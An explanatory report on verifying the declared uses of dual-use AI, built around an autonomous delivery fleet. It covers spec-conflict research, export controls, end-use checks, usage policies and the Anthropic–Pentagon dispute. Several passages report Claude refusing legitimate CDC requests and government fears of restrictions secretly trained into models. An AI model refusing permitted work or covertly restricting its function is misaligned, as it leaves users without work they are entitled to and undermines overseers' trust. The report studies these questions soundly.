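A verifier can replace the firm's stated purpose with five lists: the functions the system may perform, the functions it must not perform, its users, the places where it operates, and the modifications its owner may make. Next to each entry, the verifier writes down the observation that would prove it false and the access someone would need to make that observation. An entry is still too vague if nobody can think of such an observation. If the firm refuses the access, the verifier has to report the claim as unchecked.

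The firm should not write the list of prohibited functions alone, because it could leave out the ones it expects to be used. Foreseeable misuse, as the AI Act defines it, is a good source of entries, and the port's guards and dockworkers may know more about such misuse than the firm's lawyers.

Here are six claims for the delivery fleet, each covering one calendar year.

| Claim | What would prove it false | Access needed |
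|---|---|---|
| Permitted functions: every trip moves goods for a listed site, or takes the vehicle to charging or repair. | A logged trip, or distance on the odometer, that no cargo, charging or repair record explains | Vehicle logs, odometers and the operator's records |
| Prohibited functions: no vehicle will locate, follow or strike a person on request. | One vehicle that does so in a test | A vehicle, a closed yard and freedom to choose the wording |
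| Users: only the listed companies operate the vehicles, and none of them uses the vehicles to haul goods for an armed force. | An operator's account in another name, or a haulage contract with an army | Account records, contracts and company registers |
| Places: all 400 vehicles stay within the listed sites. | A position outside them, or a vehicle that its operator cannot produce within 24 hours | Serial numbers, position records and short-notice visits |
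| Modifications: every vehicle runs a registered software version, and owners change only maps, language and speed limits. | A file whose hash is not on the register, or any other changed setting | Files or attestation reports from vehicles that the verifier picks |
| Control: the route planner accepts tasks only from the examined language model. | A vehicle that drives to coordinates sent from another computer | A vehicle, its interface documents and an engineer |

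The army depot's twenty vehicles were consistent with the firm's original sentence, since carrying shells is logistics, but they would contradict the claims about users, places and trips. The depot could switch off its position records, but it would then have to present the vehicles within 24 hours. An unexplained trip or a missing vehicle counts against the firm. This rule is borrowed from the chemical treaty, under which a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless an exception applies.

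Precise claims can also exclude honest operators. For example, some commercial ports handle army freight and could not truthfully sign the claim about users. Such a port would have to negotiate an exception, perhaps for food and tents but not ammunition, and the verifier would then need access to cargo manifests.

Copying the driving software and installing it in a different vehicle would not make any of the six claims false. The firm could add a claim that no such copy exists. Finding a copy would disprove that claim, but no realistic amount of access would give anyone much reason to believe it.

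Engineers combine claims like these in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. Brundage and colleagues (2020) described a version that the aviation, nuclear and defence industries often use. In it, smaller claims support a main claim, and arguments link the smaller claims to evidence. Anything asserted without justification counts as an assumption. The fleet's assurance case would have to list "operators record their cargo honestly" as an assumption, and a reader could see how many of the six claims depend on it.

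### When the rules contradict each other

The claim about prohibited functions comes from the firm's model specification, which can be faulty. Suppose one rule requires the vehicles to obey movement instructions from site staff and another forbids them from following people. If a dockworker says "follow me to bay six", the vehicle breaks a rule whether it obeys or refuses, so a tester cannot mark either response as correct.

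Published specifications contain conflicts of this kind. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) applied their tool, VeriSpec, to OpenAI's Model Spec. They divided the text into 405 rules, recording when each rule applies, what behaviour it requires and its level of authority. Comparing every pair would have required more than 80,000 checks, so they sorted related rules into 32 groups. They compared only rules of equal authority, because the Model Spec already gives precedence to the higher rule when levels differ.

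A language model then examined each group five times. It could report a conflict only if it described a concrete situation in which both rules applied, argued that no response could satisfy both, and explained why nothing else in the document settled the matter. The model reported 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five. When the researchers dropped the requirement for an argument, the same model reported 221 conflicts, of which only three were real. It found none that the reviewers accepted when it was given the whole document and just asked for conflicts.

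Three of the five concern ordinary requests:

- A user asks for comments on a piece of broken code and wants only code back. One rule forbids changes the user didn't ask for, and another requires code that runs.
- A developer wants a bare translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for automatic processing. The model must add no comment, but it must also point out false premises.
- A user wants a fictional speech in favour of slavery. The model should state that human rights violations are wrong, but it should not impose its own view on creative work.

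The fourth matters more to a verifier. The Model Spec requires models to obey local law and to disclose when they leave something out for legal reasons, but a law may forbid that disclosure. If a secrecy law covered a port's military cargo, a vehicle's language model could not follow both rules when an inspector asked about the cargo.

The fifth case is less convincing. A parent who has put a child at risk asks the model to tell her she is not a bad mother. One rule permits polite reassurance and the other forbids flattery, but the model could follow both by withholding the reassurance, so the case does not seem to meet the researchers' definition of a conflict. OpenAI responded positively to all five reports and began internal discussions. Nobody knows how many conflicts the tool missed.

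In an earlier study, *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in specifications by testing how models behave. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between two values, such as fairness to poor customers and a company's profits. They gave these to 12 models from four companies and scored how strongly each answer favoured a value. In more than 70,000 scenarios the models diverged sharply, some favouring a value that others opposed.

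The researchers then compared answers from five OpenAI models with the Model Spec. All five broke it together 5 to 13 times more often in the scenarios where models disagreed most. Many of these scenarios involved contradictory or ambiguous principles, such as assuming good intentions while withholding risky information. But disagreement is an indirect sign of a faulty rule. Xie and colleagues point out that models may differ because of their training, and a real contradiction goes unnoticed if every model resolves it the same way.

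Zhang and colleagues also had three models judge whether answers complied with the Model Spec. The models' agreement was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The port authority could check its own claims in a similar way before signing anything, by giving two assessors the same hundred test results and seeing how often they reach the same verdict. If they often disagree about whether a vehicle "followed" someone, the claim needs rewriting before anyone tests it.

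Developers often update their specifications, so findings about one version may not hold for the next. Xie and colleagues audited the Model Spec of 18 August 2026, and Zhang and colleagues used an earlier version. Later versions may resolve some of the conflicts they found and introduce others. Repeating the VeriSpec audit on each new version would be cheap, since the original run cost $55.62 plus the reviewers' time.

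The fleet's firm could also revise its specification. The port authority can guard against this by tying the six claims to a dated copy of the document and recording that copy's hash, so that any new version requires a new check.

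## Checking the declared user and use

Export officials have long checked who will receive an item (the end user) and what they will do with it (the end use). Suppose the firm applies for a licence to ship the 400 vehicles and their software to the foreign port authority. The licensing officer has to apply several legal tests. The early ones mostly concern the item itself, and the declared use matters most in the last.

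### From the control list to the catch-all

The officer first looks for the item on a control list, which describes military and dual-use items by technical specification. Many countries base their lists on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states that agree on common entries. An electric delivery vehicle probably wouldn't match any entry, so the officer examines its software next.

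Software needs a licence if it has its own entry on a control list or, as SIPRI explains, if its maker "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Suppose the firm changed the planner so that its army customer's vehicles keep driving when they lose their radio link. If those vehicles are on the military list, an officer could fairly call that version specially modified for them. The port's version would probably need no licence, although it shares nearly all its code with the army's. Some states interpret "specially designed or modified" more strictly than others, so the answer may depend on where the firm is based.

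Export law classes information as "technology", separate from software. The term covers blueprints, models, manuals and technical help, but only if they are "required" for an item to achieve the performance or function that put it on the control list. A manual for a missile carrier's launch controls would meet that test, but a textbook on steering would not, even if the carrier's engineers had read it.

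The rules generally exempt basic scientific research, information in the public domain and software that anyone can buy in a shop, so Betaflight is likely to be exempt.

Finally, a catch-all control can require a licence for an item that is not on any control list. It applies if the item is destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the systems that deliver them, or for a military end use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. The vehicles could fall under this rule without any change to their design. But the rule depends on someone knowing or suspecting the true use, and an ordinary military use outside embargoed countries may not trigger it.

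### Algorithms, training data and models

The officer could also ask how the firm made its models, but the learning algorithms would reveal little. SIPRI judges that in most cases these algorithms have too many applications to count as "required", even when the finished model needs a licence.

Curated training data is better evidence of purpose, because its labels reflect the developer's goals. Arms manufacturers often label their own data or commission a private data set, which makes it easier for an officer to show that a model was specially designed for a weapon. SIPRI makes an exception for methods that learn from large unlabelled collections. Developers mostly train language models this way, so the officer would learn more from the vehicles' labelled camera images than from the text used to train their speech software. The recordings of dockworkers that the firm used for fine-tuning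 would also be worth examining.

How easily a trained model can be classified depends on how specialised it is. If it only recognises types of warship, its purpose is fairly plain. A general model sold off the shelf could also end up in a weapon, but SIPRI concedes that controlling every such model would seriously disrupt trade and AI development. It suggests that governments state which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons, and add entries to control lists for particularly sensitive technologies such as facial recognition.

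The firm ships the finished model but keeps the images, which are the most useful evidence, so the officer has to request them and trust that the firm hands over all of them.

### The Chinese, American and European rules

China is moving towards listing AI technologies by name. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), its ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed on 16 October to add 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. The catalogue contains prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and restricted ones, which need a licence (Covington, *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2023).

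The draft includes a purpose test. It would ban the export of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) if they serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). 荣's Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) adds that the ban would cover only high-performing agents used specially or mainly for such work. "Mainly" would be hard to apply to a product that a firm sells to both ports and an army.

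The draft would require a licence for the core technology of a large model if training took at least 10^26 calculations, if the model has at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or if it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The exemptions are broad. A ministry spokesperson says in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the controls would not apply to technology that is already public, or to products made with listed technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that access through websites, apps and programming interfaces would also be exempt, and 荣 reports the same of small models running on local devices. If the delivery firm were Chinese, its vehicles would probably be exempt both as products and as devices running a small model.

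The public could comment on the draft until 15 November 2026. From publication until a revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, stating the recipient, destination, expected value and use.

The United States has dropped its own list entry for AI models. A January 2025 rule created the entry, which covered certain model weights, but four months later the government announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deleted the entry. While the entry was unenforced, the government still restricted individual models. In June, the government asked Anthropic, an American developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, according to Chan (2026) in *China implements 'necessary'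 restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the government lifted the limits on 30 June after a security review.

The November rule controls advanced chips by their use. An exporter needs a licence to send them anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

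This rule also covers changes of use after delivery. A data centre that bought its chips to serve local customers could need a licence if it later took on Chinese customers. A similar rule for the fleet would require the port to apply again before lending its vehicles to an army. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

In the European Union, Regulation 2021/821 has governed dual-use exports since September 2021. It counts sending software electronically as an export, so it applies to new weights for the vehicles as well as to the vehicles themselves. Its catch-all clause covers military end uses in countries under an arms embargo, but the text adopted in 2021 defines "military end-use" narrowly, as building an item into listed military equipment or using it to produce or maintain such equipment. An unmodified delivery vehicle that carries shells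 to a store arguably fits neither description, so the army depot could perhaps have ordered its twenty vehicles under its own name without triggering this clause.

### Statements and visits

Officials usually begin with an end-user statement, a signed document in which the buyer names the final user, describes the use and often promises not to resell the item without permission. A dishonest buyer can easily sign one, but it gives investigators names and addresses to check, and grounds to prosecute if the statement is false. Since December 2024, China has required exporters of dual-use items to disclose the intended use and final user, according to Caixin Global's *Caixin Explains China's New Export Controls and How They Will Work* (2024).

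Some governments also send officials to check in person. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses American dual-use exports, makes pre-licence checks before it decides on an application and post-shipment verifications after the goods arrive. Analysts in the United States use trade records, licences and intelligence to choose a shipment. An officer then visits the buyer, tries to find the item and confirm its use, and collects evidence.

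The officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying with the licence and the regulations. "Unfavourable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as an item in the wrong hands. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish, perhaps because the company refused entry or nobody could find its premises.

BIS can put a company on its public Unverified List if BIS cannot confirm that the company is a legitimate buyer. Suppliers then cannot use licence exemptions for that customer, and they must get a signed statement from it before supplying even goods that need no licence. The listing is not an accusation, and a company can get off the list by passing a check. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes a Chinese equivalent for importers and end users who do not cooperate with verification.

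### What the American checks found

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Only 54 took place before a licensing decision. The bureau handled about 30,500 applications in the 2025 calendar year, so it made roughly one pre-licence visit for every 560 applications. It decided nearly all applications using documents and intelligence, without a visit.

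The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) gives detailed results for 676 checks from the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years that mainly concerned diversion to Russia or Belarus.

| Rating | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavourable | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | 94 | 14% |

Officers were thus more than twice as likely to get no answer as to find signs of a violation. These shares don't apply to exports in general, because the analysts were trying to pick suspicious shipments. Their methods also varied. One looked at transactions from the past 12 months, another went back up to five years, and most of those interviewed did not know or use the bureau's main targeting guide. BIS checks less than 1% of exported items a year, and the auditors concluded that this gives no assurance that the checks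 reduce the threat.

Even a favourable rating may have little evidence to support it. The auditors found that 111 of the 157 files they reviewed lacked shipping records or other evidence from the visit. Staff later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could not find even the officer's trip report.

The bureau often failed to act on bad results as well. It put none of the 29 unverified cases from 2022 on the Unverified List, and only eight of the 65 from 2023. One company it left off had ignored the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer had recommended listing the company, and BIS supervisors blamed staff turnover for the omission.

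GAO, Congress's auditor, raised a different concern in a review of firearms exports. International Trade Administration staff do some of the checks, but their main job is to promote American exports, and they had no guidance on separating the two duties. This affects a minority of checks, since the bureau's own officers made about 88% of them in 2025.

The State Department checks exports of weapons and other defence goods through a programme called Blue Lantern, and its results look worse than those of the dual-use checks. More than a third of the cases it closed in the 2024 fiscal year were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. The share fell to just under a third in 2025, according to the same law firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The two programmes cover different goods and choose their own cases,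 so the fivefold gap between their results doesn't measure the difference in how often their buyers cheat. Better figures may follow for some dual-use buyers, because BIS must now report each year on licences and end-use checks involving companies on its restricted lists, according to Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025).

### How many vehicles to inspect

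A verifier who cannot visit all 400 vehicles can choose some at random. Suppose that someone has diverted or altered 20 of them. The first vehicle the verifier picks is sound with probability 380/400. If it is, the next is sound with probability 379/399, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance of missing all 20, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of finding at least one:

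$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-D}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

*N* is the size of the fleet, *D* is the number of diverted or altered vehicles and *n* is the number inspected. The expressions in brackets count the ways of choosing *n* vehicles from the sound ones and from the whole fleet. With *N* = 400, *D* = 20 and *n* = 55, the chance of missing all 20 is 4.8%, so the verifier has just over a 95% chance of finding at least one.

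Smaller diversions are much harder to find. If five vehicles are diverted, the verifier needs to inspect 180 to have the same 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one is diverted, the verifier needs to inspect 380. An inspector who looked at only 1% of the fleet, or four vehicles, would have a 19% chance of finding at least one of the original 20.

The formula holds only if the verifier has a complete list of the 400 serial numbers and draws from it at random. The operator must not be able to influence the draw or swap vehicles during the inspection. The verifier must count any vehicle the operator cannot produce as diverted, because a diverted vehicle will usually be somewhere else.

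Picking ports at random instead of vehicles can miss alterations concentrated at one port, though the verifier will be tempted to do it to save on travel costs. Suppose the fleet is spread evenly over 20 ports and one port has altered all 20 of its vehicles. A verifier who visits three ports at random and inspects every vehicle there checks 60 vehicles, more than the formula requires, but has only a 15% chance of visiting the port with the altered vehicles.

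The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises every altered vehicle it inspects. If an inspection reveals an alteration only half the time, 55 inspections have about a 76% probability of finding at least one of the 20 altered vehicles. If the alteration is in the software and the inspector looks only at the vehicle, the probability is zero even if the inspector looks at all 400, because an altered vehicle would still be in the right yard with the right serial number and a load of furniture. To detect new weights or settings, the inspector has to compare the software with the examined version, for example by hash or attestation.

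### Resale, downloads and open releases

An end-user statement covers only the buyer the exporter knows about. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. The case was undecided when the bureau described it. The November rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to five countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and cites the risk of diversion. On a smaller scale, a dealer with a genuine warehouse could order 60 vehicles from the delivery firm, pass a visit before the sale, and then sell 20 of them to the army depot.

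Border officials cannot see software sent over the internet. According to SIPRI, enforcement in these cases depends on methods such as audits that use digital forensics to look for traces of the transfer on the exporter's computers. A buyer may also gain control of the technology without moving it, by acquiring the company that owns it. 荣 describes how Manus, which develops AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to be bought by Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, the Chinese government ordered the parties to cancel the deal. China's registration rule now covers cases in which a foreign party takes control of the owner of a listed technology.

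When a developer releases software openly, officials have no particular end user to check. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would meet the Chinese draft's criterion of being among the world's ten most capable models, but 荣 expects the rules to have no real effect on it because its developer has already published the weights. China also plans near-automatic licences for companies that want to publish listed AI technology. If the delivery firm published its autonomy stack, an army could run a downloaded copy even if all 400 vehicles passed every visit.

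## Limits on use in contracts, licences and pledges

Export officials mostly act before delivery, but a developer can add limits that last as long as the customer uses the product. Righetti and Boulanin describe such terms as standard practice among major AI and robotics companies. For example, the firm that makes the 400 delivery vehicles could forbid its customers to haul ammunition. The clause has little effect unless someone can notice when a customer breaks it, though a licensing officer might still find it reassuring.

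### Who would notice a breach

An acceptable-use policy lists what customers agree not to do with a service. Anthropic has one for its language model, Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company also trains the commercial version to avoid some tasks and runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Such safeguards work only where they have access to the customer's requests.

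With that access, monitoring need not take much work. Suppose the delivery fleet sent its 20,000 daily instructions through a filter, and two of them were orders to follow someone. If the filter caught 95% of such orders and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest, it would raise about 102 alarms a day, of which about two would be real. One reviewer could check them all in an afternoon. But the filter would find nothing at the army depot, because nobody there would give such an order.

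A developer that publishes a model's weights never sees users' requests, so it has to rely on a licence. Meta's terms for Llama prohibit military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national-security agencies and their contractors. The American and Chinese armed forces are both reported to use Llama, but only the American forces have permission, even if both run identical files. Outsiders learned of the Chinese use because researchers there described it in published papers, so an army that published nothing might never be caught. Many open-source licences, including Betaflight's, don't restrict the software's purpose, so using Betaflight in an attack drone doesn't breach its licence.

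A seller can demand evidence in a sales contract. The delivery firm could require buyers to keep trip logs, admit inspectors and ask for its consent before reselling a vehicle. Repair requests would also show the firm where a vehicle is, and remote diagnostics could show how far it has driven. But a contract binds only the parties to it. If a dealer sold twenty vehicles to the depot, the firm could sue the dealer and stop supplying parts and updates, but the army would not have broken any promise. The firm also profits from its sales, so a verifier should not assume that it checks buyers thoroughly.

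In an open letter of October 2022, six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software that makes them work, and not to help others do so. They also pledged to review customers' intended applications where possible. Television pictures revealed the armed Unitree B1, but to establish whether Unitree had broken the pledge, an investigator would need the company's orders and correspondence, which the letter gives outsiders no right to see. The pledge also does not cover unarmed military work, such as carrying shells.

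### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Unusually detailed evidence about usage limits has become public through a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The department had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, since March 2025. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for instance, offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

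In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

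Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Formal designations under two laws followed within days.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a separate reason for each limit. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic's position was that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. The German broadcaster DW reported that Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, had said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he pointed out is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. A contract for "all lawful uses" doesn't permit illegal surveillance, but Anthropic was worried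 about surveillance that is legal only because lawmakers did not foresee it.

Anthropic also denied wanting a say in military operations. In its public statement of 26 February, it accepted that the department makes military decisions, and in a later statement it described the two exceptions as covering broad areas of use. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

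For the government, the central issue was who sets the limits on military use. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the President and the department, "not a tech company". On this view, elected officials and the law set the limits on a lawful military operation, and a supplier has no mandate to add more. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) also made the practical argument that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of essential software leaves commanders uncertain whether it will work.

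Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the department's risk assessment, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either limit. He also pointed to an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Before the designations, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

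The evidence about access contradicts Michael's warning. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model it has handed over. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. So if the department had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic's own data would not have revealed it. The company had no technical means of checking or enforcing the two rules it was defending, and the court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

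But a supplier can also influence a model before delivery. Anthropic can't update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. Each replacement is a chance to build in new restrictions, and the government told the court it feared Anthropic might do so secretly. Anthropic answered that the department and its cloud providers test every new model before approving it. The usefulness of these tests depends on how well they find undisclosed restrictions.

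### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public.

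Lin noted that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security. On 4 March, two days after the date on his risk assessment, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining reason for treating Anthropic differently from its rivals was distrust of the company.

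On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under the other law, a 2018 statute on buying information technology. That statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its function. The majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026) relies on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. It adds that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once, and that the dispute over the foreign operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

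According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. The majority also dismissed the point that Anthropic has no remote off-switch, reasoning that the department will need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each one in training.

The record contains at least one such refusal. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The California court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. The refusals show that a restriction can block legitimate government work without anyone intending it, but because they came from a commercial model, they are weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a war.

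Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 statute as aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, and thought it was never meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes.

The two rulings differ more on the government's motive than on the statutes. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the penalties, while the appeals court held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

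The designation under the 2018 law therefore stands, although Lin set aside the other. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

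The appeals court's reasoning creates a problem for anyone who relies on refusals as evidence of a civilian purpose. The port authority wants a language model that refuses to track people, but an army could treat the same refusal as a supply-chain risk. A firm that sells to both therefore has a reason to train separate versions. A verifier who had tested only the port's version would know little about the army's.

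The Pentagon also has to enforce its own ban. In March its chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Installed copies of Claude are fairly easy to find, but contractors had also used Claude to help make products they supply to the government. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on such products. The Justice Department maintained that the designation in that case did not stop contractors from using Claude under a general licence to write software for national-security systems, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A stricter rule would have been hard to check, since code written with Claude may look no different from other code.

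### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. His January order also left those suppliers little room to negotiate, because it covered every AI contract.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its stated safeguards were cloud-only access, filters that OpenAI would run itself, and the involvement of security-cleared staff. In a leaked internal message, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day his company lost the government's business, and he later apologised for the message.

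Cloud-only access keeps a model's weights on servers, so nobody can load them into a drone that works without a connection. This limits the model's use in autonomous weapons, although it could still help choose targets for one from the cloud. Cloud-only access does not guarantee that the developer can see what customers do. The Pentagon accessed Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, and Anthropic saw none of the prompts.

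A developer's cleared staff can look at classified work if the customer lets them. But secrecy laws may prevent them from describing a breach to the public, or even to colleagues without a clearance. An outside verifier might therefore have to accept the developer's word that its staff had found nothing.

Filters have a different problem under an "all lawful uses" contract, which forbids only illegal uses. A request to match a list of phone numbers to home addresses might be a legitimate search for foreign agents or illegal surveillance of Americans. The difference could depend on a court order or on the nationality of the people listed, and the filter may have no information about either. Anthropic had no access to the log of requests, but its two limits would have been somewhat easier to apply to it, since a reviewer can judge the scale of a search without knowing the legal authority for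 it.

### When the developer cannot look

How much a developer can monitor depends mainly on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | Who else could notice a breach, and how |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own cloud | Requests, answers and account details | The customer's staff, from their own records |
| A classified network | Nothing, unless the government admits its cleared staff | Government auditors, from logs; insiders who report what they saw |
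| A robot working offline | Nothing until someone uploads the logs | The owner or an inspector, from the robot's memory; witnesses |
| Downloaded weights on someone else's computers | Nothing | Journalists and intelligence agencies, from papers, tenders or captured equipment |

The delivery vehicles run their language model on board, so the firm cannot see the instructions unless the operator sends them. To enforce its ban on hauling ammunition, the firm should use the contract to require operators to keep every instruction and trip record for a year and let an inspector copy them. This would cost almost nothing, because a year's 7.3 million instructions, at 200 bytes each, would take up about 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. An operator could delete entries before the inspector arrived, so the inspector should also compare the logged trips with the vehicles' odometers.

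## Auditing and certifying the software

The port authority's staff can copy trip logs and read odometers, but few ports employ anyone who can judge driving software. Buyers without that expertise usually ask for a certificate.

### What a certificate covers

Suppose the firm shows the port a certificate stating that version 4.2 of its driving software, used in fenced yards at up to 18 kilometres an hour, met a named safety standard on 1 September 2026. Each of these details limits what the port can conclude. Version 4.3 may brake differently. The assessors did not consider vehicles on public roads. The standard may not cover customers or weapons, and the assessors could not have accounted for a fault discovered in October.

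Aviation regulators apply such limits strictly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the European regulator, EASA, considers both a machine-learning model and the computer that runs it. A manufacturer that changes the computer must work out which evidence still holds, and the earlier approval does not carry over automatically. The port would have to check separately that its vehicles still run version 4.2.

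### An assurance case for stopping

Assessors of autonomous vehicles often work from an assurance case, which engineers call a safety case when the claim is about safety. Suppose a firm wants to show that its vehicle stops for people. An engineer first states precisely what the firm is claiming, which might be that in a fenced yard, at up to 5 metres per second (18 kilometres an hour), the vehicle stops before touching anyone standing or walking in its path. The engineer then divides this claim into smaller ones and finds evidence for each.

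| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Perception: the vehicle detects a person at least 15 metres ahead. | 3,000 staged crossings without a miss |
| Planning: the software orders a stop whenever it detects a person in the path. | A formal proof of the stopping rule |
| Braking: the vehicle stops within 15 metres of detecting a person. | Brake tests on dry and wet concrete |
| Setting: the vehicle stays in the yard and below the speed limit. | Tests of the speed limiter and map boundary |

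The braking claim is the easiest to check. If the brakes take half a second to act and then slow the vehicle by 1.5 metres per second every second on wet concrete, the stopping distance is:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 5 \times 0.5 + \frac{5^2}{2 \times 1.5} \approx 10.8 \text{ metres}$$

That leaves about 4 metres to spare.

The perception claim is harder. If the software missed one person in 1,000, testers would have only a 5% chance of seeing no misses in 3,000 independent crossings. The absence of misses is therefore good evidence that the true rate is lower, but it may be far too weak for a whole fleet. If each of the 400 vehicles meets someone in its path ten times a day, the fleet has 4,000 encounters a day, and a rate just under one in 1,000 would still mean almost four misses daily.

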